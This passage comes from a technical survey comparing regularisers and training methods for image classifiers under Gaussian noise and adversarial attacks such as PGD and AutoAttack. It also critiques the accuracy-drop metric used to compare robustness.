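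Hoffman and colleagues saw the transition in their MNIST results. Their step size was 1/255, so a pixel could reach the cap after 32 steps. They attribute a kink in one PGD curve to the cap.

The attack's starting point complicates this reading. Johansson and colleagues used torchattacks, a PyTorch library of attacks, and kept its default settings except for the cap and step size. In the library's current code, PGD starts by default from a random point within the full cap. If the release they used did the same, a pixel could already be 32/255 from its original value before the first step.

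For a linear score, and ignoring the limits at black and white, it is easy to calculate how much of the largest possible damage the attack does on average:

| Steps | Clean start | Random start |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25% | 23% |
| 8 | 50% | 44% |
| 16 | 100% | 75% |
| 32 | 100% | 100% |

The random offsets mostly cancel at first, so the two columns start close together. Later, the random start is slower because some pixels begin on the wrong side and must move up to 64/255. The number of steps still roughly limits the size of the perturbation, but until step 32 instead of step 16.

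A random start also makes the left end of the PGD curve partly a noise test. The start adds uniform noise with a standard deviation of about 0.07 to each pixel, whereas one PGD step moves a pixel by only 0.008, so after one or two steps the perturbation is still mostly noise. On black pixels, clipping removes the negative noise, which brightens them by 0.03 on average.

The iteration count also means something different for Square. Square starts by moving the pixels by the full cap, so more iterations improve its search but never allow a larger perturbation. If a method leads under PGD at ten steps but trails under Square at ten iterations, the reversal may come from this difference in what iterations measure as much as from the penalties.

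### Distances along random directions

Johansson and colleagues also tried to explain the attack results by measuring the distance to the decision boundary. They sampled points uniformly on spheres of different sizes around each test image, and used a binary search to find the smallest sphere on which some sampled point got a different label. On FashionMNIST, the networks with Frobenius and exact spectral penalties had larger distances on average than the others. On KMNIST, the distances were similar for all the regularised networks.

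These distances did not predict the attack results. On KMNIST, weight decay gave distances as large as the other penalties did but protected poorly against attack. Johansson and colleagues conclude, contrary to an argument by Hoffman and colleagues, that larger regions around the images do not necessarily make a network robust. They suggest that the shape of the loss also matters, since an attack can more easily increase a smooth loss with large gradients.

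A simpler explanation is that sampling random directions overestimates the distance to the boundary. The true distance, in the attack's own norm, would completely predict the result of a perfect attack. By the earlier √d rule, a random direction on an MNIST-sized image typically reaches a flat boundary only at about 28 times the shortest distance. Taking the best of many samples lowers the estimate slowly, and with 1,000 samples per sphere it would still be nearly nine times the true distance.

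Johnson and Rim measured the difference in a real network. Moving MNIST images along random directions by up to 30% of each image's ℓ2 length changed about 1.9% of the network's labels. AutoAttack changed 28% of them with perturbations no more than a third as long.

The sampled distances are therefore closer to a measure of noise robustness. On KMNIST they agree with the noise test, since both show little difference between the penalties. On FashionMNIST they agree less, because the distances differed and the noise results hardly did. The choice of images may explain this. Johansson and colleagues used one randomly chosen network per method and measured distances only for images that all the networks classified correctly. That restriction excludes many of the images closest to a boundary, which produce most of the errors under weak noise.

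The spheres also measure distance in ℓ2, while all three attacks had an ℓ∞ cap. The experiment therefore gives good reason to distrust distances estimated by random sampling, but little evidence against the idea that boundary distance determines robustness to attack.

### Penalties that reverse the order

In *On 1/n neural representation and robustness*, Nassar, Sokol and colleagues (2020) based a penalty on recordings from the mouse visual cortex, where a few patterns of activity account for much of the variation between neurons and the rest account for gradually less. The penalty pushes a network's hidden layers towards the same profile, in which the variance of the nth strongest pattern is proportional to 1/n. They compared it on MNIST with a penalty on the squared gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels.

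The gradient penalty did better than the weight penalty under FGSM and 40-step PGD. Under white noise, the gap narrowed for fully connected networks, and the weight penalty did better for convolutional networks.

The reversal comes from three training runs per method and depends on two choices of penalty strength. Nassar and colleagues tried three strengths for their own penalty and showed the best. For the gradient penalty they used 0.01, a value Hoffman and colleagues had applied to the Jacobian of the scores. But this penalty applies to the gradient of the loss, which weights each row of the Jacobian by the error in that class's probability. That gradient is close to zero whenever the network is confident and correct, so a network can reduce the penalty by making its scores larger, which can also mask its gradients. Without a gradient-free attack, it is hard to tell how much of the gradient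 penalty's lead under PGD was real.

A more recent penalty improves robustness to both Gaussian noise and adversarial attacks. In *Robust Convolution Neural ODEs via Contractivity-promoting regularization*, Zakwan, Xu and Ferrari Trecate (2025) penalise the weights of neural ODEs, networks whose layers act as small time steps of a differential equation. With this penalty, two slightly different inputs should move closer together as they pass through the layers. The penalty pushes each neuron's influence on itself to be negative and larger in magnitude than the sum of the absolute weights connecting that neuron to others.

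Over ten training runs on MNIST, the penalty raised average accuracy from 45% to 79% under Gaussian noise with σ = 0.2, and from 63% to 86% under PGD with a budget of 0.02. Clean accuracy stayed at 98%. The contraction itself can't easily explain gains this large, because the paper's settings guarantee only that distances shrink to 82% of their original size, and the layers before and after the differential equation are not constrained this way. The penalty probably also changes how those layers train.

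The same experiments include a near-tie under attack with a clear difference under noise, the opposite of the pattern that Johansson and colleagues found. It appears on FashionMNIST when Zakwan and colleagues keep the penalty and change the size of the network's convolution filters, the small grids of weights that slide across the image:

| Network | Clean | Noise, σ = 0.2 | Noise, σ = 0.3 | PGD, ε = 0.02 | PGD, ε = 0.03 |
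|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty, 3 × 3 filters | 88% | 47% | 35% | 29% | 11% |
| Penalty, 3 × 3 filters | 88% | 72% | 55% | 47% | 26% |
| Penalty, 5 × 5 filters | 88% | 65% | 48% | 44% | 23% |
| Penalty, 7 × 7 filters | 88% | 61% | 42% | 47% | 25% |

Networks with 3 × 3 and 7 × 7 filters tie under PGD but differ by 11 to 13 points under noise. With ten runs each and standard deviations of five points or less, this difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Training length could contribute, since Zakwan and colleagues allowed up to 30 passes through the data for the larger filters and 20 for the smaller ones. This compares architectures, not penalties, but it shows that neither test is simply a more sensitive version of the other.

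Variation between runs also matters when judging the near-tie reported by Johansson and colleagues. The MNIST networks that Zakwan and colleagues trained without the penalty all scored about 98% on clean images, but their accuracy at σ = 0.1 averaged 65%, with a standard deviation of 23 points between runs. If other networks vary even a quarter as much, an average over five runs can easily hide a difference of several points.

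### A penalty that works only for small changes

Johnson and Rim propose a penalty that needs no derivatives with respect to the pixels. It starts from the fact that a ReLU returns the average of its input and the absolute value of its input. For any particular vector z of inputs to a layer, a reflection turns z into the vector of its absolute values. The ReLU layer therefore acts on z as

ReLU(z) = (I − vvᵀ)z,

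where I is the identity matrix and v is a vector of length 1 that depends on z. Substituting this for every ReLU and multiplying out splits the network into a part that is the same for every image and a correction that depends on the image. With L layers, the correction acts along at most L − 1 directions in pixel space. Johnson and Rim call this a low-rank Householder expansion, after the mathematical name for such reflections.

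Johnson and Rim's MNIST network has seven of these directions, out of 784 dimensions. To check whether attacks use them, they removed the component along the seven directions from the changes AutoAttack had found. This reduced the share of labels that changed from 28% to 9%. Removing the component along seven random directions instead reduced it only to 25%.

To compute the penalty for each layer, training takes the part of the signal that the ReLU removed, passes it through the remaining layers without their ReLUs, and adds a random multiple of the result to the network's scores. The penalty is large if this addition would change the network's own prediction. An epoch takes 12.7 seconds, compared with 110.5 seconds for adversarial training with 40 PGD steps.

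Johnson and Rim tested the networks with AutoAttack in two norms. They state each ℓ2 budget as a fraction of the image's own ℓ2 length, which is about 9.2 on MNIST, so a budget of 0.02 is an absolute change of about 0.18. The table gives the loss in percentage points from each network's own clean accuracy, which was about 99.5% for all three:

| Attack | No defence | Householder penalty | Adversarial training, 40 steps |
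|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2, 0.02 of image length | 0.85 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| ℓ2, 0.10 of image length | 28.01 | 11.06 | 5.77 |
| ℓ2, 0.15 of image length | 81.94 | 39.20 | 23.43 |
| ℓ∞, 0.075 | 32.92 | 11.98 | 4.55 |
| ℓ∞, 0.15 | 99.48 | 86.96 | 51.70 |

They report that the penalty matches 40-step adversarial training for relative ℓ2 budgets up to 0.012, and 3-step adversarial training up to 0.02. It falls behind at larger budgets, which they expect because the expansion describes the network only near the original image.

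The match at small budgets is weaker evidence than it sounds. At a budget of 0.012, even the undefended network loses only 0.38 points, and all the networks, defended or not, score within ten test images of each other. Larger budgets are more informative, and at those the penalty gives substantial protection, but clearly less than adversarial training.

The size of the budgets explains much of why the penalty also seems to fail faster under ℓ∞ attacks. An ℓ∞ budget of 0.15 allows ℓ2 changes of up to 4.2, three times the largest ℓ2 budget in the table. Budgets that do similar damage to the undefended network make a fairer comparison. An ℓ2 budget of 0.10 lowers that network's accuracy by 28 points, and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.075 lowers it by 33. The Householder penalty reduces these losses by 61% and 64%, so the norm makes little difference to how much it helps. Adversarial training reduces them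 by 79% and 86%, although Johnson and Rim trained the network only against ℓ2 changes.

They did not test Gaussian noise, so their comparison can't show whether the penalty would rank differently under it. They also chose the penalised network from 25 training runs by its validation accuracy, so the comparison gives no spread between runs for judging the smaller gaps.

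## Changing the training images or labels: noise, adversarial examples, mixing and label smoothing

Johnson and Rim's penalty protects less well against larger perturbations because it depends only on how the network behaves near the original image. Training on altered images avoids this limit because the network learns from points farther away. These methods can add random noise or an adversarial perturbation to an image, or blend it with another image, and some also change the labels.

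### Noisy training images

Gaussian noise augmentation adds fresh noise to each training image and keeps its label. Ford and colleagues draw a new σ between zero and an upper limit for each image, so the network also trains on nearly clean images. The method should help most on the noise test, because the training images contain the same kind of noise.

For small noise, it is also close to a derivative penalty. Take a linear classifier with two classes, margin m and weights w, and let p be the softmax probability of the correct class. Averaging the loss over the noise, to second order in σ and without clipping, gives

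average loss ≈ clean loss + (σ²/2) × p(1 − p) × ‖w‖₂².

The terms that are linear in the noise cancel because positive and negative draws are equally likely. This leaves a penalty on the ℓ2 norm of the weights, which also determines a linear classifier's noise error. But the penalty shrinks as the classifier grows confident, because its factor p(1 − p) falls from 0.15 at p = 0.81 to 0.001 at p = 0.999. With stronger noise, the approximation breaks down, and training acts directly on the noisy copies that the classifier gets wrong.

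*Supervised Learning Has a Geometric Blind Spot* (Rajput, 2026) adds a penalty that doesn't fade, the squared distance between the network's internal representations of an image and its noisy copy. For small σ, the penalty is about σ² times the squared Frobenius norm of the representation's Jacobian. Rajput proves that this holds only if the noise has the same variance in every direction. Any other zero-mean noise penalises some directions more than others.

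In Rajput's main experiment, which trained a small vision transformer on CIFAR-10, the extra penalty made almost no difference to accuracy on noisy images. At σ = 0.1, accuracy was 51.8% with ordinary training, 74.4% with training on clean and noisy copies, and 74.2% when the penalty was added to that.

The strength of the training noise mattered much more. With the penalty in place, training at σ = 0.05 instead of 0.20 lowered accuracy by 23 percentage points when the test noise was 0.20. Training at 0.20 instead of 0.05 lowered it by only 1.4 points when the test noise was 0.05. If noise augmentation does badly in a comparison, the training noise may have been weaker than the test noise.

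A network trained with stronger noise can still generalise poorly to noisy test images. Ford and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network at σ = 0.15, and it classified 99.9% of the noisy training images correctly but only 77.5% of the noisy test images.

### Adversarial training images

Adversarial training attacks the current network at every update and trains it on the resulting images, with their original labels. For a two-class linear classifier, the worst change within an ℓ∞ budget lowers the margin by ε‖w‖₁, so the classifier trains as if its margin were

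m − ε‖w‖₁.

Adversarial training therefore acts on the ℓ1 norm of the weights, while noise augmentation acts on their ℓ2 norm.

This suggests that adversarial training should help under noise more than noise augmentation helps under attack. A linear classifier that makes 1% errors at σ = 0.1 has an ℓ2 boundary distance of 0.23, as calculated earlier. If its weights point in a random direction, then on CIFAR-10 their ℓ1 norm is about 44 times their ℓ2 norm, and an ℓ∞ change of 0.23/44, or about 1.3/255, can change its prediction. To withstand the common ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, it would need an ℓ2 distance of about 1.4, and it would then make only 1% errors at σ = 0.6. Noise augmentation is unlikely to achieve this. Ford and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network misclassified 38% of the test images when trained and tested at only σ = 0.25.

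A network could also resist ℓ∞ attacks by concentrating its weights on fewer pixels, which lowers the ℓ1 norm without lowering the ℓ2 norm. This would help less against Gaussian noise.

*Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* proves a link of this kind for deep networks, using an attack that maximises the change in the scores. If no ReLU switches on or off within the budget, the network is exactly linear there, and a change δ in the pixels changes the scores by Jδ. The largest possible change in the scores is then ε times an operator norm of J, which is the largest factor by which J can stretch a change. If pixel and score changes are both measured in ℓ2, this is the spectral norm. Training against the attack is then the same as penalising that norm. The theorem covers PGD in the limit of a very large step size, where each step becomes a round of power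 iteration.

Ordinary adversarial training does not meet these conditions exactly. It usually attacks the cross-entropy loss, and perturbations within a realistic budget can switch some ReLUs on or off. The paper finds that the correspondence still holds to a good approximation as long as the Jacobian stays roughly constant within that budget.

The link also suggests why training against FGSM may fail. FGSM's single step corresponds to one round of power iteration, which generally doesn't find the direction that the network stretches most. The network may learn to resist the FGSM perturbation but remain sensitive in the direction that PGD would find.

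### Mixed images and softened labels

Mixup blends two training images pixel by pixel and blends their labels in the same proportion. A blend of 70% cat and 30% truck has a target of 0.7 for "cat" and 0.3 for "truck". CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image into another and mixes the labels to match. Label smoothing leaves the image unchanged and spreads a small share of the label, often 0.1, evenly over all classes. With ten classes, the correct class has a target of 0.91 and each of the others 0.01.

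None of these methods trains directly against small perturbations. Mixup trains the network to change its predictions gradually along the line between two training images. If only the first image shows a cat and the two are 15 apart in the ℓ2 norm, the probability of "cat" should fall from 1 to 0 over that whole distance. But this constrains the network only in directions that lead towards other images, and an attack can use a different direction. A faintly blended second image resembles a perturbation, so some gain under noise is plausible. There is less reason to expect a gain from CutMix, because every pixel keeps its value from one image or the other.

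Label smoothing mainly limits the gap between the correct class's score and the others. The ordinary loss always falls as this gap grows, but with ten classes and a smoothing share of 0.1, the smoothed loss is lowest when the gap is ln 91, or about 4.5. Reaching that gap doesn't require the decision boundary to be further from the training images. Smoothing may, however, make the scores level off near those images, where the gradient would be small and a poor guide to the nearest boundary. That would weaken one-step attacks in particular.

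### Changes of order on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet

*An Empirical Evaluation on Robustness and Uncertainty of Regularization Methods* (Chun, Oh and colleagues, 2019) compares many of these methods. The table below shows the drop in accuracy under each perturbation, in percentage points, calculated from the paper's error rates by subtracting the clean error from the error under that perturbation. The noise column averages several kinds of noise, including Gaussian, over five severities. The attack is FGSM with ε = 8/255.

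On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, they used a large convolutional network called PyramidNet-200:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Drop under noise | Drop under FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 83.6% | 58.2 | 67.8 |
| Gaussian noise augmentation | 80.5% | 35.1 | 65.6 |
| Adversarial logit pairing | 75.3% | 45.2 | 26.6 |
| Cutout | 83.5% | 73.2 | 74.5 |

Adversarial logit pairing is adversarial training with an added penalty on the difference between the network's outputs for the clean and attacked versions of an image. Cutout blanks out a random square in each training image.

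After subtracting clean accuracy, noise augmentation beats logit pairing by 10 points under noise but loses to it by 39 under FGSM. The ranking also reverses in raw accuracy, where noise augmentation scores 45% under noise and 15% under FGSM, compared with 30% and 49% for logit pairing.

On ImageNet, Chun and colleagues used ResNet-50, a common convolutional network:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Drop under noise | Drop under FGSM |
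|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.3% | 54.9 | 68.2 |
| Label smoothing | 77.7% | 54.8 | 51.3 |
| Mixup | 77.4% | 50.5 | 53.0 |
| CutMix | 78.4% | 59.3 | 47.4 |
| Mixup and label smoothing | 77.6% | 43.0 | 47.0 |

Ordinary training and label smoothing perform equally well under noise but differ by 17 points under FGSM. Mixup does better than CutMix under noise but worse under FGSM.

The two networks tie under noise, but they may differ at weaker noise levels. The ordinary network scores only 21% on average over the noisy images, so at the highest severities both networks have probably lost most of the accuracy they could lose. Chun and colleagues also don't report how much scores vary between training runs, so a gap of a few points could come from retraining.

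Comparing the two datasets makes the gains under FGSM look less secure. On CIFAR-100, label smoothing alone reduces the drop only from 67.8 to 66.1 points, and CutMix increases it to 74.7. The networks also differ, so this doesn't prove that the gains are an artefact. But if CutMix reliably moved boundaries away from the images, it should not show a gain of 21 points under FGSM in one table and a loss in the other.

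### What happens under stronger attacks

FGSM scores are only upper bounds on worst-case accuracy. In the test of logit pairing, Chun and colleagues also used the same attack, FGSM at 8/255, for both training and testing. The network may therefore have learned to resist that single step and little else.

Exactly this happens in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, where Zhang and colleagues compare networks trained against different attacks. These are their results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

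| Training | Clean | Noise, 0.1 | Noise, 0.2 | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.8% | 49.8% | 16.4% | 0.0% |
| FGSM examples | 87.2% | 88.9% | 59.9% | 0.0% |
| PGD examples | 82.0% | 95.3% | 77.0% | 45.8% |
| MART | 78.6% | 94.3% | 78.3% | 51.3% |
| PAT | 82.4% | 95.5% | 80.6% | 32.5% |

(The noise scores can exceed clean accuracy, so they evidently count only images that the network classifies correctly without noise.)

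Training on FGSM examples raises the score under the weaker noise from 50% to 89%, but the network still misclassifies practically every image under PGD. Zhang and colleagues find the same on CIFAR-100, where the noise score rises from 27% to 65% and accuracy under PGD stays at zero. One-step adversarial training can therefore improve the score under noise without providing any worst-case robustness.

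Logit pairing works better when the training examples are stronger. In PRBench, Zhang and colleagues used it with iterative attacks to train on CIFAR-10, and accuracy under AutoAttack was 48.4%. So logit pairing can give real worst-case robustness, although the size of its lead in the CIFAR-100 table remains doubtful.

PRBench also tests a method from *Probabilistically Robust Learning* that draws many noisy copies of each training image and trains on the ones with the highest loss. The resulting network scores 33.5% under 20-step PGD but zero under both AutoAttack and a 20-step Carlini–Wagner attack. If the benchmark had used only PGD, this form of noise training would have seemed to give substantial worst-case robustness.

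The gains from Mixup, CutMix and label smoothing need the same scrutiny, because Chun and colleagues measured them only with FGSM. These gains, 15 to 21 points on ImageNet, are smaller than the 33 points that disappeared for the network trained on high-loss noise. Until someone confirms them with an ensemble of attacks such as AutoAttack, they do not establish that these methods moved any decision boundaries.

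One-step results can also change with the budget. Rajput tested virtual adversarial training, which penalises changes in the prediction along the locally worst direction and doesn't need the correct label. The drops below are computed from Rajput's accuracies for the CIFAR-10 transformer:

| Training | Noise, σ = 0.1 | FGSM, 1/255 | FGSM, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 18.6 | 23.1 | 25.9 |
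| Virtual adversarial training | 21.8 | 16.3 | 56.1 |
| Noise augmentation | 5.9 | 22.6 | 35.8 |
| Noise augmentation and matching penalty | 6.4 | 20.8 | 36.2 |

Virtual adversarial training has the largest drop in accuracy under noise, the smallest under the weakest attack and the largest under the strongest. This pattern may be unreliable. The ordinary network's accuracy falls only from 47.3% to 44.5% when the attack budget quadruples, which is one of the warning signs of a failing attack. FGSM probably overshoots on this network, as it did in the earlier three-pixel example, so the ranking at 4/255 may reflect how well FGSM works on each network. The figures also come from a single training run per method.

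### One phenomenon or two

Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions about whether robustness to noise and robustness to attack go together. Ford and colleagues argue that errors on noisy images and adversarial examples are the same phenomenon, because both come from misclassified inputs close to the clean images. If so, training that removes these nearby errors should improve results on both tests.

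They found that it did on CIFAR-10. Adversarial training raised accuracy under shot noise by more than 20 points, and noise augmentation with σ up to 0.1 raised it further, to 91.8%. Noise augmentation also moderately improved accuracy under 100-step PGD, though less than adversarial training did.

Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019), in *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?*, answer yes to the question in their title. They sorted ImageNet photographs into five broad classes, such as birds and dogs, and trained a ResNet-18 in several ways. One network trained on ten common perturbations, including Gaussian noise, blur, rotation and changes of contrast. Four others trained on adversarial examples from different attacks. The scores are accuracy under the perturbation divided by clean accuracy, so 1 means no loss:

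| Test | Ordinary | Ten common perturbations | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.91–0.96 |
| Blur | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.91–0.94 |
| Loss of contrast | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.73–0.78 |
| Brightness | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.86–0.88 |
| Average of all ten | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.84–0.85 |
| PGD | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.27–0.42 |

Training on common perturbations greatly improved the Gaussian score but left the network with no robustness to PGD. Its scores under the three other white-box attacks, which use the network's own gradients, were no higher than 0.08. Adversarial training did not change the average score over the ten perturbations. Laugros and colleagues conclude from these two results that the two kinds of robustness are independent.

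Their table contradicts this in one direction for Gaussian noise. All four adversarially trained networks score at least 0.91, compared with 0.81 for the ordinary network. The average stays the same only because losses on contrast, brightness, colour and translation cancel the gains on noise and blur.

Ford and colleagues found the same mixture of gains and losses. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training lowered accuracy from 92.2% to 77.0% under contrast changes and from 90.4% to 72.7% in simulated fog. But average accuracy across all fifteen corruptions rose from 76.3% to 80.9%, because eight of them are kinds of noise or blur. Laugros and colleagues kept only one kind of noise and one kind of blur, since robustness to one kind carried over to the others in the same group.

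Recalculating Ford and colleagues' average in that way, with all the noises counted as one corruption and all the blurs as another, almost removes the disagreement. The ordinary network then averages 81.0% and the adversarially trained one 81.3%. The two studies therefore agree about what adversarial training does, and their averages differ mostly because they include different corruptions.

Whether noise training protects against attacks is harder to settle. Laugros and colleagues found no protection, but their test could easily have missed a small gain. They drew the attack budget at random between 0.005 and 0.05 on the 0-to-1 pixel scale. On a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, even the smallest budget allows an ℓ2 change of 1.9. A network could double its boundary distance from 0.2 to 0.4 and still fail on every image. Ford and colleagues measured the distance from images to the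 boundary and found that noise augmentation increased it. Both results fit the linear calculation above, in which noise training helps against attacks, but far too little to withstand the usual budgets.

They also mixed Gaussian noise with nine other perturbations, so their results don't show how noise training alone affects robustness to attack. PRBench comes closer to isolating this effect because it includes a network trained only on uniform noise. PGD fooled that network on almost every image, and it also scores zero under AutoAttack.

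### How adversarial training compares with noise training under noise

PRBench also reports results under Gaussian noise, and on these adversarial training seems to beat noise augmentation at its own test. Zhang and colleagues report the share of correct predictions that survive the noise. Multiplying this share by clean accuracy gives an estimate of accuracy on all the test images, leaving out the few that noise happens to correct:

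| Measure | Gaussian noise training | PGD training |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 93.3% | 83.8% |
| Predictions kept, noise level 0.03 | 99.2% | 99.5% |
| Predictions kept, noise level 0.08 | 92.2% | 96.7% |
| Predictions kept, noise level 0.12 | 70.5% | 91.5% |
| Estimated accuracy, noise level 0.03 | 92.6% | 83.4% |
| Estimated accuracy, noise level 0.08 | 86.1% | 81.0% |
| Estimated accuracy, noise level 0.12 | 65.8% | 76.7% |

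PGD training keeps a larger share of its correct predictions at every level, but it starts with fewer. Noise training therefore gives more correct answers at the two weaker levels, and PGD training gives more at the strongest. Zhang and colleagues emphasise the share kept, and conclude that adversarial training generally improves robustness to random noise with little or no downside. But it also lowers clean accuracy by almost ten points, which matters considerably if most images are clean or only slightly noisy.

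Weak training noise may also explain part of noise augmentation's collapse at the highest level. Zhang and colleagues attribute the collapse to poor generalisation beyond the range used in training, and Rajput's results show how damaging that mismatch can be. Ford and colleagues trained on stronger noise and found that noise augmentation beat adversarial training by nine points under shot noise. A fair comparison would tune the training noise as carefully as the attack.

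Rajput gives a theoretical reason to expect adversarial training to do less well under noise. An attack perturbs each image in one harmful direction, so training against it may leave the network sensitive in others. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, PGD training reduced the Frobenius norm of the Jacobian from 34.6 to 3.0, the lowest of any method. But it also separated the classes inside the network less well than any other method. The average distance between images of the same class, divided by the distance between class centres, rose from 1.09 to 1.35.

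That ratio describes clean images, however, and doesn't predict the noise results well. Rajput trained a simple classifier on each network's internal representations and tested it with Gaussian noise at σ = 0.1. Accuracy fell from 67.3% to 63.8% with PGD training, and from 68.2% to 52.4% with ordinary training. PGD training kept a larger share of its accuracy than any other method in the table. So if adversarial training leaves a blind spot, it does not appear to be Gaussian noise.

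### Training between noise and attack

PAT, the last method in the table from *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, aims for damage between the typical and the worst case. To make a training example, it starts from a random image and alternates between adding Gaussian noise and taking a gradient step, which raises the loss and pulls the image towards the original. This produces random samples in which more damaging changes are more likely, rather than the single worst change the attack can find.

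On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, PAT and PGD training differ by less than half a point in clean accuracy and score 95.5% and 95.3% under the weaker noise. Under PGD attack, PAT scores 13 points lower than PGD training and 19 points lower than MART, a form of adversarial training that gives extra weight to images the network finds hard. The difference in clean accuracy is too small to explain the 13-point gap. The weaker noise can still separate networks, since ordinary training scores only 50% under it.

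Zhang and colleagues credit part of PAT's success to a weighting that reduces the influence of the most extreme examples. This seems unlikely, because with the value of 0.001 they suggest for the weighting's main setting, an example with a loss of 10 would get a weight only 1% lower than an example with no loss. Yet when they add the same weighting to FGSM training on a larger network, accuracy under PGD rises from zero to 42.6%. It's more likely that FGSM training sometimes collapses, and happened to do so only in the run without the weighting, than that a 1% change in weights made the difference.

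If so, comparing PAT with and without the weighting gives a rough idea of how much scores vary between runs. The gaps are usually below one point but reach three points for the larger network. PAT's lead of 0.3 points over PGD training under weak noise is within that variation, but its deficit of 13 points under PGD is far too large to be explained by it. PAT also trails PGD training by 15 points on the larger network, and by 5 and 7 points on CIFAR-100.

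Noise can also be added inside the network. In *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) recorded how altered images changed the activity in the second layer of a small convolutional network for FashionMNIST. They then added Gaussian noise with the same pattern of variances and correlations as those changes to that layer, and retrained the later layers on clean images. For comparison, they used uncorrelated noise with equal variance for every neuron.

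| Test | Structured noise | Equal, uncorrelated noise | No internal noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, severity 4 | 82% | 62% | 59% |
| Auto-PGD, ε = 0.16 | 33% | 4% | 0% |
| Square, ε = 0.16 | 75% | 59% | 6% |

Structured noise has the best score in every row, but the rows describe different networks. Preble and colleagues usually derived the structure from noisy images for the noise test and from attacked images for the attack tests. They also made the internal noise stronger for the attacks. A single network might not achieve all three scores.

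Their transfer experiment is more relevant to whether the two kinds of robustness share a cause. Under Auto-PGD at ε = 0.18, the network scored 33% with structure derived from Gaussian noise and 25% with structure derived from Auto-PGD itself. At ε = 0.04, the scores were 69% and 72% respectively. Random noise and attacks evidently disturb the second layer in similar ways, at least in this small network.

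The scores under attack may be too high, because internal noise can mask the gradients unless the attack averages them over many draws of the noise. Even without that correction, adversarial training scored 74% under PGD at ε = 0.1, compared with 57% for structured noise.

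## The accuracy drop from the clean baseline: what it corrects and where it misleads

A score such as 74% under attack depends on both a network's clean accuracy and how much accuracy it loses when the images change. Training can affect these separately. In PRBench, networks trained with PGD kept a larger share of their correct predictions under Gaussian noise than networks trained with noise, but their clean accuracy was almost ten points lower. The accuracy drop measures only the loss, as clean accuracy minus accuracy under a perturbation.

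### From one model to a mean

Let A₀ be the clean accuracy of one trained network, and let A_s be its accuracy on the same test images at perturbation strength s, which stands for σ or ε. The drop at that strength is

drop(s) = A₀ − A_s,

in percentage points. The mean accuracy drop averages this over training runs.

Each run's drop should be measured from that run's own clean accuracy. Suppose three runs score 90%, 92% and 94% on clean images and 70%, 72% and 74% under noise. Every run loses 20 points, so the standard deviation of the drop is zero. A tester who averages the clean and noisy scores separately also gets a drop of 20 points, but may then treat the two sets of scores as independent and report a standard deviation of 2.8 points. Using only the best run's clean accuracy as the baseline is worse, because it raises the average drop to 22 points.

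A paper can also average the drop over perturbation strengths. It should say which averages it took, because "a mean drop of 15 points" could describe ten runs at one noise level or one run at ten levels.

### What the subtraction corrects

Without the subtraction, a regulariser that only raises clean accuracy would look more robust. In the ImageNet results of Chun and colleagues, ShakeDrop, which adds random noise to a network's intermediate layers during training, raised accuracy under noise by 2.5 points, from 21.4% to 23.9%. But it also raised clean accuracy by 1.7 points, so the drop shrank only from 54.9 to 54.1 points. Johansson and colleagues subtract the baseline for the same reason, as their clean accuracies on KMNIST differ by more than two points.

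In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) use an example to argue for separating robustness from accuracy. One model's accuracy falls from 80% to 75% on a harder test set, while another's falls from 90% to 76%. They call the first model more robust because it loses 5 points rather than 14, although it is slightly less accurate on the harder images.

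The subtraction assumes that each extra point of clean accuracy should bring an extra point of accuracy under the perturbation. Suppose a regulariser raises clean accuracy from 80% to 85% and noisy accuracy from 60% to 63%. The network is now more accurate on both clean and noisy images, but its drop has grown from 20 points to 22.

### How a worse classifier can have a smaller drop

A classifier that gives every image the same label is useless, but its accuracy drop is zero. With ten equally common classes, it scores 10% on clean images, under noise and under any attack.

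Less extreme cases are harder to spot:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 90% | 60% |
| Accuracy under noise | 72% | 45% |
| Drop | 18 points | 15 points |
| Retained-accuracy ratio | 0.80 | 0.75 |

B has the smaller drop, but A keeps a larger share of its clean accuracy and classifies far more noisy images correctly. B's accuracy had less room to fall because it started lower. With ten classes, noise strong enough to reduce both models to guessing would lower A's accuracy by 80 points and B's by only 50.

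Strong attacks make this worse. If an attack reduces every network's accuracy to zero, each network's drop equals its clean accuracy, so the network with the lowest clean accuracy appears the most robust. In the CIFAR-10 results of *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, ordinary training and FGSM training both scored 0.0% under PGD, but their drops were 93.8 and 87.2 points. FGSM training looks better only because its clean accuracy was 6.6 points lower.

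On CIFAR-100, Chun and colleagues' results across all fifteen kinds of corruption, including noise, blur and weather effects, give a different answer for each measure:

| | Ordinary training | Adversarial logit pairing |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 83.6% | 75.3% |
| Accuracy on corrupted images | 54.9% | 50.0% |
| Drop | 28.7 points | 25.3 points |
| Retained-accuracy ratio | 0.66 | 0.66 |

Logit pairing's accuracy drop is 3.4 points smaller than the ordinary network's. The two tie on the ratio of corrupted to clean accuracy, but logit pairing is 4.9 points less accurate on the corrupted images, so the ordinary network is the better choice for classifying them. The drop is more useful to a researcher studying how training changed the network's sensitivity, but even then the smaller drop may only reflect lower clean accuracy.

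### Averages that hide a crossing

Suppose one model loses 1, 5 and 40 points of accuracy at three increasing noise levels, and another loses 4, 10 and 25. Their mean drops are 15.3 and 13 points, so the second model looks more robust. But the first loses less at the two milder levels, and its mean drop is higher only because of the strongest level.

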